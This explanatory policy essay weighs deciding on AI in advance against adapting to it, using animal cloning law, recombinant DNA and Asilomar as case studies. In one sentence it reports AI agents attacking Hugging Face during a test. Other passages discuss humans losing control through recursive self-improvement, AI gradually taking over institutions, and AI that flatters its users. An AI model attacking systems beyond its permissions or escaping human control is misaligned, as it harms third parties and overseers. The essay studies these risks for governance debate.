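The case for adapting relies on the premise that societies have absorbed disruptive technologies without first agreeing to them. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), pedestrian deaths on British roads rose with the car and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden American stock market crash in 2010, the authorities introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

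Computer security is a closer parallel to AI. The internet allowed worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, to cause billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and distributing repairs faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Software that finds flaws on a scale no human could match has been freely available for years. Narayanan and Kapoor say it became a core tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. They admit that the transition was rough. For a time, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

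These cases show that societies often correct the problems a technology causes, but not that they do so without serious harm along the way. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades to put in place after people widely understood the harm. The sample is also biased because writers looking for examples of adaptation tend to choose problems that somebody solved. Supporters of adaptation can reply that banning cars in advance would not have been wiser. That is probably true, but speed limits could have come sooner.

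### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge agreed that people choose technologies in ignorance, but his conclusion was more demanding than Thierer's. If mistakes are inevitable, he argued, decision-makers should prefer options whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct cheaply, even when current forecasts favor another option. He later identified features that make a technology hard to correct, including large units, long construction times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure.

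Suppose a city does not know how much electricity it will need in twenty years. It can add small power stations one at a time, or order a single giant plant that takes a decade to build. If demand falls, the city can cancel the next small station, but with the giant plant it may have to keep paying for a half-built project. Small stations may cost more per unit of electricity, but in Collingridge's view the flexibility can be worth the extra cost.

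This remedy still requires a decision at the start, since some technologies would fail the test before anyone built them. When applied to AI, it does not fully support either camp. The data centres behind frontier AI have several of the features on Collingridge's list. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor still cautiously recommend open release, because dependence on a few companies is also dangerous. Both irreversible release and dependence on a few companies can limit later choices, and Collingridge's principle does not establish which concern a government should put first.

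### Values that change with the technology

The arguments so far concern mistakes of fact. In *Exploring Techno-Moral Change* (2009), the Dutch scholars Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink argue that technologies also alter the moral standards by which people judge them. People who assess a future technology tend to imagine the technology changing while morality stays the same. The three scholars recommend scenarios in which both change, and use an obesity pill as an example. If such a pill became cheap and safe, people might stop treating weight as a matter of willpower, or they might start blaming those who refused to take it.

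John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra classify the ways technology changes morality in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023). A technology can add options or make existing choices easier or harder. It can create new relationships, or shift the burdens and the balance of power within existing ones. It can also change what people perceive, through new information or new metaphors. Mechanical ventilators, for instance, gave doctors a new option. Patients whose brains had permanently stopped working used to stop breathing soon afterwards. Ventilators could keep their hearts beating, so doctors had to ask whether such patients were alive. Many countries now recognise brain death, a category earlier generations had little use for.

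On this view, a decision made before a technology arrives holds the people who later live with it to values formed without that experience. Public opinion of IVF became much more favourable after it arrived, and a permanent ban based on first reactions would have overridden the views people formed later.

The later verdict is not necessarily better. People may accept a technology because they have come to depend on it, as Barnett describes, or simply because they have got used to it, as people who live beside a motorway may stop noticing the noise. A drug that made people content with whatever happened to them would be extremely popular with its users, but that popularity would be a poor reason to approve it. AI systems that flatter their users or keep them company raise a milder version of the same worry.

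No test conclusively separates learning from habituation, but later approval is stronger evidence of learning if it is also common among people who can still refuse the technology, and if they can name something they learned, such as that a feared injury did not occur. The argument from moral change weakens the case for permanent prohibitions more than the case for temporary ones, because a temporary prohibition leaves a later public free to judge again.

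### Iterative deployment

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for a form of trial and error called iterative deployment, in which developers release successively stronger systems so that they and society can learn from each before the next. It said a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, give governments time to regulate, and allow society to work out what it wants while the stakes are still fairly low. OpenAI saw the alternative as developing powerful AI in private and releasing it to an unprepared world.

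Part of this argument is sound, since people can hardly deliberate about systems that companies keep secret. Releases have also exposed faults that testing missed. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the developers of "Sydney", Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, apparently did not expect conversations to last more than a few turns, and that it behaved bizarrely in longer ones. But iterative deployment works only if society has time to learn from one system before the next arrives, and the company that profits from the next release decides when it happens. Iterative deployment also does little about dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

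In 2026 OpenAI made an exception to iterative deployment, the approach it still uses for its products. Narayanan quotes a post in which the company says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe, and that whether to proceed must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". On this one kind of development, OpenAI agrees with those who want society to decide before the technology arrives. The passage he quotes does not explain who would make the democratic choice or how, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* is similarly vague about public buy-in.

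### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for adapting to AI in particular. They call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and the slower changes in organisations and laws that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric power did little for measured productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let early versions learn by crashing. If AI spreads at a similar rate, institutions will have years to respond even if research goes very fast.

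Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. It includes early warning systems, duties to report accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws before attackers do. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread.

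In May 2026 they refined the argument, stressing that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs but not its misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change. Safety from misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions could delay misuse by only that long.

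Narayanan, writing alone, made a larger change in September 2026. He described "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop of AI systems improving AI systems, as the point at which people could lose control, and as a better target for regulation than computing power. He still doubted that it would lead to superintelligence. But the original thesis held that AI's risks arise mainly in deployment, and such a loop could run inside a company before the company deployed anything.

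It may be hard to write a rule for this exception. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a blog essay giving an OpenAI employee's personal view, supports laws that keep people in control of AI development but warns against treating every use of AI in AI research as dangerous. Such uses are already routine. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), several leading companies report that AI writes most of their new code, though no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successor.

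Critics also dispute the comparison with electricity. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Its policy advice is still close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, because it holds that an abnormal technology makes it more urgent not to slow down defensive uses. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if their view is mistaken, it is more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong, so governments have good reason not to rely on it alone.

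### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability while treating its existence and spread as fixed. They compare this to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build defences against the warming that happens anyway.

One way to sort the possible measures is by the point at which each interrupts the chain of events leading to harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing personal emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal sensitive files. In the worst case, the files come from an arms manufacturer and the criminal sells them to a foreign state.

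| Type of measure | What it changes | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the harmful use harder or riskier to attempt | Companies hide staff contact details; courts punish offenders, which deters others |
| Defence | Makes an attempt less likely to succeed | Staff training, software that flags suspicious emails, a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files |
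| Remedy | Limits the damage after a success | False documents planted among the real ones; incentives for engineers with unwritten know-how not to work for the foreign state |

A society also needs a process for choosing among such measures. Bernardi and colleagues describe a three-step cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, then put some into practice and measure whether they work. In the email case, incident reports might show that staff no longer recognise the fakes. The company could test new training against better warning software, adopt whichever prevents more break-ins, and start again when the criminals change their methods. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the ability to keep repeating this cycle, and the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on the idea by proposing ways to measure it.

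Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to controls on AI itself. They think these controls will become less practical as training gets cheaper, the same trend that led Scher and colleagues to propose restrictions on research. They also recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages to give society time to adapt, so they are closer to the advocates of a slowdown than Thierer is.

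### Harm that outruns correction

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some harm may become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly. Advocates of a slowdown stress both dangers.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the speed problem as a gap, *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>, between what AI systems can do and people's ability to understand and restrain them. They caution that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare.

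Outsiders have little information about how fast the gap is changing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics objected to the heavy redactions in the public version and noted that the company's spending on computing had grown even faster. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated. This should trouble those who favour adapting as the technology arrives, because their approach depends on noticing errors and correcting them.

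One reply is that a severe disaster need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence of a dangerous failure does not show that the harm would spread, that every attempt to stop it would fail, or that people could never recover, and that each of these claims needs its own argument. This is a useful check on careless claims about extinction, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do while those arguments are incomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because they have no comparable past events or precise models behind them. By the same reasoning, nobody can be confident that people would correct a failure in time.

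Adapters can argue that people will notice and resist harms that build up slowly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over human institutions because they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. He argues that organised opposition could redirect or reverse the trend. However, he expects serious social conflict along the way, so the resistance might itself be destructive, and it would do little against a harm that took only days.

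The best answer to the concern about fast harms is that restrictions can also fail suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if a society relies on keeping dangerous AI in few hands, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could leave it unprotected. They therefore want defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find flaws in their own software. This argument strongly supports building defences under any policy. Because a government could use a slowdown to build them, the argument is weaker as a reason to reject one.

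Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such defences require many public bodies to legislate, spend money and share information, and that the American federal government does this badly. They call its record on resilience "underwhelming", and warn that governments that fail to prepare may later have to impose harsher, less effective controls. In May 2026 they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and audits.

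## Animal cloning from 1997 to 2026

Much of the disagreement between those who would decide early and those who would adapt depends on whether public argument ever produces a decision. Animal cloning is a good test of this. In February 1997 scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, alarming people in many countries. The technique improved slowly and few livelihoods depended on it, so legislators had nearly three decades to decide what to allow. By 2026 the European Union had given up trying to write a special law on cloning, and Canada had shelved a change to rules it had introduced in 2003 as a temporary measure.

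### How nuclear transfer works

Each cell in an animal's body contains all of the animal's DNA but uses only the genes it needs. Before 1997, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Cloning Controversy* (1997), scientists thought the unused genes in an adult's cells had somehow switched off for good. If so, no such cell could give rise to a new animal.

Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, proved this wrong by making Dolly the sheep. They used nuclear transfer, which means placing the nucleus of a body cell in an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. They worked in four steps:

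1. They took cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe, grew them in a laboratory and starved them of nutrients until they became dormant.
2. They took unfertilised eggs from sheep of a different breed and removed the nucleus from each egg.
3. They put an udder cell next to each emptied egg and applied electric pulses. The pulses made the two fuse, and also made the egg start developing as if a sperm had fertilised it.
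4. They let the embryos grow for a while, then put the ones that had developed properly into the wombs of other ewes.

The lamb had the same nuclear DNA as the ewe that supplied the udder cell. A few dozen genes lie outside the nucleus, and the lamb's came from the egg, so she was not a perfect copy.

The method failed far more often than it worked. Wilmut's team started with 434 eggs, 277 of which fused with udder cells, according to Oxford University Press' *Genomic Equivalence and Cloning*. The team recovered 247 embryos, but only 29 had developed far enough to transfer. Thirteen ewes received them, and one became pregnant and gave birth to Dolly. *Nature* published the results on 27 February 1997 as *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells*.

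People usually quote the success rate as one in 277, which counts all the fused eggs. The rate was one in 29, or 3.4%, for embryos placed in a womb. Minnesota Daily's *Scientists clone adult mammal for first time* reported that Wilmut expected the method to improve and thought a dairy farmer might one day make a few clones of the best milk producers.

### The surprise of February and March 1997

One newspaper headline read "Cloned Sheep in Nazi Storm", and the cover of the German magazine *Der Spiegel* announced the fall of man. Much of the alarm was about cloning people, which many governments later banned. The British member of parliament David Alton wanted research suspended until someone had assessed the ethics. US President Clinton ordered an inquiry.

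*Why weren't we ready for Dolly?* (1997), an editorial published on 2 March in the British newspaper The Independent, argued that the cloning of an adult mammal had been foreseeable for a decade. It said politicians had failed to distinguish the impossible, such as a time machine, from the merely difficult. The writer expected little from ethics committees, whose verdicts stood only until commerce or "the next childless couple" made the next step acceptable. Democracies claimed that radical changes needed the people's assent, the editorial argued, but few people had any effective influence over technology. Its remedy was to teach the public enough biology to take part in the decisions.

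The claim about foresight is only partly fair. Cloning broke no law of physics, but when scientists had tried to clone adult frogs, the tadpoles never matured. In 1993 one of Britain's best-known embryologists called human cloning "almost as unlikely as building a time machine". The leader writer quoted this as an example of complacency, but it also means that a minister who asked an eminent expert for advice might have heard that there was nothing to prepare for.

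Even a government that foresaw the technique and followed the newspaper's advice in 1987 could easily have prepared for the wrong questions, which is the information problem in the Collingridge dilemma. The editorial writer thought human cloning could be routine within decades, that it might show how to prolong life indefinitely, and that people should already be thinking about societies in which nobody has to die. The writer did not mention food, but regulators on two continents later spent years dealing with the sale of meat and milk from clones and their offspring.

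### "Plenty of time to sort out the ethics"

Dolly's makers seem to have thought it unreasonable to expect a full discussion before the research began. Northern Virginia Community College reproduces an unsigned statement on the subject that appears to be theirs, since it refers to "our work". The statement argues that science moves in small steps, so it is unclear at which step the researchers should have consulted anyone, or whom. It adds that the technology was still at an early stage and society had time to consider which uses to accept, so governments should regulate the uses and not the technique.

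A Scottish biotechnology company had paid for the Roslin research because it wanted to breed animals that produce drugs in their milk. Public discussion could have started with that use before Dolly was born.

About ten years later, Wilmut's co-author on the book *After Dolly* made the same argument about time in an essay for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity. He said people had "plenty of time to sort out the ethics", since the uses of cloning were developing slowly and many countries already regulated them heavily. He was sure society would resolve many of the difficult questions to most people's satisfaction.

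He was right that there would be time, but the later history of cloned farm animals gives little support to his forecast that people would use it to reach agreement.

### Breeding stock, horses and pets

Companies tried to sell cloning almost at once. By August 1997 a firm in Wisconsin said it had cloned more than ten adult Holstein cows, though none of the calves had been born yet. Cloning remained expensive, and a breeder who paid for a clone would lose money by selling it as beef. Breeders usually clone an outstanding animal and sell the clone's semen or embryos to other farmers. The resulting calves have two parents and are not clones. Shoppers are therefore much more likely to eat the offspring of a clone than a clone, which is why so much of the political argument was about offspring.

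In 2008 the United States had only about 600 animal clones, most of them breeding animals, according to an agriculture official quoted in HealthDay's *Foods From Cloned Animals Safe to Eat*. By 2015 farmers in the United States, Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay were widely using semen and embryos from clones, AFP's *EU lawmakers want full animal cloning ban* (2015) reported. Nobody seems to have kept a full count. When the European Commission asked its main trading partners about cloning before drafting a law, Australia, Canada and several other countries confirmed that it took place there but could not say how much.

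Breeders have also cloned horses, including polo ponies, and companies clone dogs and cats for owners who want a copy of a pet. In an older Gallup poll, 82% of Americans opposed cloning pets, and 58% opposed cloning even endangered species, but 59% favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants. Opinion depended on the purpose, which cannot be seen in answers to a general question about cloning. Majority disapproval alone has not ended the pet trade, because a few wealthy owners are enough to keep a company in business and the people who disapprove have no part in the sale.

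### The United States: a voluntary hold

In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw that cloning might become a business. FDA's *Animal Cloning* records that the agency asked producers and researchers to keep food from clones and their offspring out of the food supply while it studied the risks. Producers agreed, although no law required it.

The FDA published a draft assessment of food from cloned animals in December 2006 and a final one in January 2008. It concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as ordinary food, and so was food from the offspring of clones of any species traditionally eaten, according to FDA's *Animal Cloning and Food Safety* (2008). The conclusion did not cover food from sheep clones themselves, although a cloned sheep had started the debate. The agency did not require labels, according to AVMA's *FDA reaches final conclusion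 that food from animal clones is safe*.

The Department of Agriculture accepted the finding but asked companies not to sell food from clones yet. It wanted a smooth transition but did not say how long that would take, according to IDFA's *USDA Backs Findings, but Urges Companies to Continue Moratorium for Now* (2008). The request did not cover the clones' offspring, which farmers could now sell as food without a label.

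Critics thought this arrangement was weak. The Consumer Federation of America (2008) pointed out that the department could not punish anyone who ignored the hold and had no promises from the cloning companies. The Federation also rejected the assurance that clones were too valuable to eat, because a company could milk a cloned cow while she was still useful for breeding, or store an animal's cells and then slaughter it. Its most important objection was that the FDA had no authority to consider moral questions.

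Congress did have that authority but used it very little. The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported that the Senate had passed a farm bill that would have delayed the FDA's assessment and kept food from clones off the market until new studies were complete. Other bills would have required labels. The farm bill that became law left out the delay, according to a later report by the Service.

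The FDA's assurance made no visible difference to moral opinion. Gallup found that 59% of Americans considered cloning animals morally wrong in May 2007, and 61% in May 2008, four months after the final assessment.

### The European Union: twelve years of negotiation

European institutions asked separate questions about safety and ethics, and received conflicting advice. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found in 2008 that meat and milk from healthy clones and their offspring were as safe as ordinary food. It also found that cloning seriously harmed animals. Surrogate mothers often miscarried because of defective placentas, and some clones were abnormal or so large that births were difficult. Many newborn clones died. The success rate was 6% to 15% for cattle and 6% for pigs. If those figures count embryos placed in a womb, the comparable figure for Dolly was 3.4%, so the method had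 improved but still usually failed.

Also in 2008, the EU's advisory group on ethics doubted that this suffering could be justified and saw no "convincing arguments to justify the production of food from clones and their offspring". The European Commission's *The placing on the market of food from animal clones* (2013) sets out both opinions.

The Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed in 2008 to simplify the approval of novel foods, meaning foods that are new to the European market. The European Parliament wanted to use this bill to ban food from clones and their offspring. National governments refused the ban on offspring, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *EU Commission renews bid to ban food from cloned animals* (2013). Final talks between the two sides failed in March 2011, so the whole bill failed.

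In December 2013 the Commission tried again with two narrower bills. One would temporarily ban the cloning of farm animals and the sale of live clones, with exceptions for research, rare breeds and medicines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). The other would ban food from clones, including imports. Neither bill covered the offspring of clones.

The Commission admitted that it had no food safety reason for a ban, and said its aim was to address "consumer perceptions", which it linked to concern about animal suffering. The ban would have cost European business almost nothing. Farmers and food companies said they had no interest in producing food from clones, and none had ever applied to sell it. Objections were likely to come from abroad, as seven trading partners, including the United States, Brazil and Canada, insisted that any measure be based on science.

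On 8 September 2015 the European Parliament voted 529 to 120, with 57 abstentions, for a far stricter law. Its *EP wants animal cloning ban extended to offspring and imports* describes a permanent ban on cloning any farmed species that would also have covered clones' descendants, their semen and embryos, and food from all of them. Renate Sommer, one of the two members in charge of the bill, said that by importing breeding material Europe was letting others "do the dirty work". The EU food safety commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, replied that the descendants of clones were healthy and that a complete ban might not survive a legal challenge.

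Negotiators made no further progress. In 2020 the European Commission listed both bills for withdrawal in its *Annex IV*, citing "no foreseeable agreement". It formally withdrew the food bill on 29 September that year, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation.

The Commission and the Parliament both wanted to ban food from clones, and national governments had said they wanted EU measures on cloning. The Parliament also wanted to ban food from clones' offspring, and it ended up with neither ban. It might have won the first if it had accepted the sale of food from offspring. Its members had a reason to refuse, since a ban covering only clones would not have affected the actual trade in semen and embryos.

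Food from clones still needs approval in the EU under a general 2015 law on novel foods, which covers it until a special law exists, according to a European Parliament summary. No company has ever applied for that approval, according to *Novel foods*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland.

### Canada: an interim rule and a pause

In 2003, Health Canada's *Food Directorate Interim Policy on Foods from Cloned Animals* classed food from clones and their offspring as novel, so nobody could sell it without a safety assessment. An adult cell is specialised, and in cloning its genes have to return to a state close to that of an early embryo. Officials did not know whether this reprogramming could affect the safety of food. The department also asked companies not to apply yet, since it did not know what an assessment should measure.

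Twenty years later, in 2023, a scientific opinion concluded that food from healthy cloned cattle and pigs and their offspring was as safe as any other, as American, European, Japanese and New Zealand agencies had already found. Health Canada then proposed to end the special treatment of these foods and held a public consultation from 26 March to 25 May 2024. It notified more than 1,200 people and organisations and received eight sets of comments, only one of them from a private citizen, according to its *Question Period Note* (2025).

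Most Canadians probably did not know about the plan, and officials could easily have mistaken their silence for consent. A columnist complained in Castanet's *Cloned foods are coming to a grocer near you* that the government had issued no press release, "just a quiet update" on a website that few people read. He accepted that the food was probably safe, but objected that shoppers would be unable to identify it, would pay the same price and would gain nothing from it. He also warned that exporters might lose European customers.

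The Pig Site's *Canada weighs approval of genetically engineered pigs* (2025) reports that Health Canada stopped its planned policy change on food from cloned animals in the autumn of 2025, after consumers and food companies objected. Health Canada's *Proposed policy update on foods derived from somatic cell nuclear transfer* describes the change as "indefinitely paused" and still maintains that the food is safe. No product from cloned cattle or pigs is approved for sale in Canada.

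The pause did not mean that the government had accepted the objectors' arguments. A briefing note for the health minister dated December 2025 still advised her to say that these foods would need no special label. In January 2026 the department approved pigs gene-edited to resist a common virus, also without a compulsory label, according to Narcity's *Gene-edited pork has been approved in Canada but labels aren't mandatory*. The two decisions are consistent, because officials had assessed those pigs first, whereas the cloning proposal would have removed the need for an assessment. But the approval showed that the pause had not given the public a veto over new kinds of meat.

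duBreton (2026), a Quebec pork producer, announced a voluntary "Verified No Cloning or Gene Editing" label for three organic products. The packages reached shops in June, according to Perishable News' *DuBreton Launches ‘Verified No Cloning or Gene Editing’ Packaging on Shelves Now* (2026). duBreton's president described the label as a matter of transparency and trust. The label also helps the company sell organic pork, so its account of "overwhelming" public concern is weak evidence of what most Canadians think.

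### A quarter of a century of polls

Gallup has asked Americans almost every May since 2001 whether they think cloning animals is morally acceptable or morally wrong.

| Year | Morally acceptable (%) | Morally wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 31 | 63 |
| 2003 | 29 | 68 |
| 2007 | 36 | 59 |
| 2008 | 33 | 61 |
| 2012 | 34 | 60 |
| 2017 | 32 | 63 |
| 2018 | 40 | 57 |
| 2019 | 31 | 66 |
| 2022 | 38 | 59 |
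| 2025 | 34 | 59 |
| 2026 | 27 | 64 |

Between 57% and 68% of Americans called animal cloning wrong in each of these polls, so most still objected after 25 years of discussion, research and commercial use. This counts against the idea that people always come to accept a technology once it exists. It is not a strong test, though, because few Americans have knowingly bought, eaten or even seen anything that came from a clone, so they have had little chance to learn from experience or get used to cloning.

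A single year's result is weak evidence of a lasting change in opinion. When the figure reached its high of 40% in 2018, Gallup suggested that Americans' growing liberalism on other moral issues might be spreading to cloning. A year later the figure was back to 31%. The 2018 poll had a margin of error of plus or minus four percentage points.

The record low of 27% in 2026 may be temporary too. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* treats the seven-point fall in a year as significant, but acceptance of birth control and gambling also reached record lows in the same poll, so people may have become stricter in general. Among Democrats, acceptance of animal cloning fell by 13 points. The share who called cloning wrong had been higher in 2003, and an unusually large 6% had no opinion.

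The question also doesn't cover whether cloning should be illegal, whether a person would drink milk from a clone's daughter, or how much they care. A vegetarian worried about suffering and a churchgoer who thinks cloning usurps God's role would give the same answer. The series starts four years after Dolly, so it cannot show whether her birth changed anyone's mind. It covers only Americans, whose views differ by religion and sex. In 2018, 64% of those who said religion was not very important to them found animal cloning acceptable, compared with 23% of those who said it was very important. Half of men accepted it, compared with 30% of women.

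### Why proof of safety did not end the argument

The evidence and expert opinion largely support the safety of food from cloned animals. Regulators in five jurisdictions reached that conclusion over fifteen years. If the public dispute had been mainly about food safety, it should have faded after 2008.

Animal welfare is a separate question from food safety, because safe meat can come from an animal whose birth involved several miscarriages and the deaths of other clones. The scientific evidence on welfare supported the critics. The Commission therefore cited EFSA's work to show that the food was safe, while the Parliament cited it to show that cloning was cruel. Better techniques could narrow this dispute, and the Commission expected that they might make cloning more acceptable, but they would not fully settle the question of offspring. The Parliament accepted that having a clone for a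 father does not make a conventionally conceived calf suffer. It objected to profiting from the suffering that had produced the father, and no test on the calf can show whether that is wrong.

The safety finding made the dispute over labels worse. Regulators reasoned that foods that do not differ need no separate label. Petetin, in *Precaution and Equivalence*, argues that treating new foods as equivalent to old ones restricts consumers' choice, because it removes the requirement to label and trace them. Many shoppers, such as those who pay more for free-range eggs, want to know how their food is produced as well as what is in it. A compulsory label would give them that information, but producers fear that shoppers would read it as a warning. The Commission rejected labels because people who object to cruelty want it to stop, and a label would allow it to continue as long as somebody was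 willing to buy the product.

Some people also think cloning is unnatural, or that scientists who do it are "playing at God". According to the statement attributed to Dolly's makers, people have been altering animals by selective breeding for about 5,000 years. Cloning is therefore not the first interference with nature, but someone can accept selective breeding and still think copying an adult animal goes too far, and measurements of protein and fat in milk are irrelevant to that belief.

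Safety was the only one of these issues on which food regulators had both evidence and clear authority, so officials in the United States and Canada concentrated on it. Their conclusion about safety was probably correct, but safety was only part of what people had objected to.

### Cloning and the four tests

| Test | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No: regulators allow food that comes from a practice most people call wrong | Partial: most citizens disapprove, but lawmakers could not agree about offspring | No: officials and objectors disagree, and nobody has clearly measured wider opinion |
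| Binding rule | Permission, with a voluntary hold on food from clones | Approval needed before the sale of food from clones; no special law on cloning farm animals | Safety assessment needed before the sale of food from clones or offspring |
| Compliance | Depends on goodwill, with no penalty for breaking the hold | Hardly tested, since no company has applied | No approved products, but offspring are hard to identify |
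| Durability | The hold on offspring ended in 2008 | The general rule has lasted; the special bans never passed | An interim rule from 2003 survives after officials tried to end it |

None of the three has settled the question. The European and Canadian rules have lasted, but, as with the ban on the unreliable sleep pill, few people have wanted to break them. Cheap and reliable cloning would be a much harder test, especially if farmers abroad adopted it and undercut European and Canadian producers. Compliance would also be difficult to check. Sommer thought officials could trace clones' descendants through pedigree and breeding records, but no routine inspection can tell a clone's grandchild from other cattle.

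The differences between the EU, Canada and the United States come more from older food law than from the debate about Dolly. The EU's first regulation on novel foods dates from 27 January 1997, one month before *Nature* published Wilmut's results. It required approval for foods made by new techniques, so food from clones stayed off the market when the special negotiations failed. Canada's rule also worked through an existing law on novel foods. In the United States, the hold was only a request. Once the FDA had withdrawn its objection, producers were free to sell food from clones' offspring because the bills in Congress had failed. Political deadlock therefore had opposite effects in the EU and the United States, because only the EU already required sellers to get permission.

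## Moratoria and bans made in advance: recombinant DNA, human cloning and gene-edited babies

Governments never settled what to allow in animal cloning, so that case cannot show whether an early decision would have held. People did decide early about three other technologies. In 1974 molecular biologists paused some of their own gene-splicing experiments, before the technique had any practical use. In January 1998, less than a year after the news about Dolly, European governments began signing a treaty against cloning people. In December 2015 an international summit set conditions for changing the DNA of human embryos, almost three years before a researcher in China ignored them.

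### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The dispute about it began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists feared it might cause cancer in people. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Berg to ask why he was taking the risk. Berg dismissed the worry at first but abandoned the experiment a few months later, according to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

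By the summer of 1973 other researchers had given *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, and the bacteria could copy it. Scientists who heard about such work at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences for guidance, and the Academy turned to Berg. The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), a letter that Berg and ten colleagues published in *Science* on 26 July. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

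- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other cells

The letter advised caution about inserting animal genes into bacteria but did not ask scientists to stop that work. It acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile research. It also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when the pause would be reviewed.

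Many scientists protested the pause, but they seem to have complied with it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls compliance universal. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a background paper for the American bioethics commission that considered human cloning in 1997, says only that there were no known violations. His wording is safer because the pause was voluntary and depended on scientists' honesty.

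### Asilomar and its narrow agenda

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people came, 60 of them from outside the United States. Most were molecular biologists, and Berg seems to have chosen them largely himself. A few lawyers also came, as did 16 reporters, who had promised to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

The participants had to decide whether to lift the pause. Their decision, which was not unanimous, appears in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Most experiments could go ahead if the safeguards matched the estimated danger. Physical safeguards ranged from laboratory coats and a ban on eating or smoking at the bench for the safest work to airlocks, filtered air and a shower on the way out for the riskiest. Biological safeguards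 relied mainly on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The statement told scientists to keep deferring a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with genes for toxins.

It also said that standards should be strictest at the start and change as people learned more. Regulators later relaxed the rules, roughly as the conference had intended.

The discussion at Asilomar stayed mostly on health hazards, which were only part of what worried people. When Berg described his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued until midnight over the ethics of human engineering and the control of behaviour, though he would have preferred to talk about health hazards. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists critical of genetic engineering, sent a document to Asilomar that, according to one of the organisers, most participants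 "just read and threw away". No member attended, and one member said that inviting a single left-winger to a conference of 150 people would have been a set-up.

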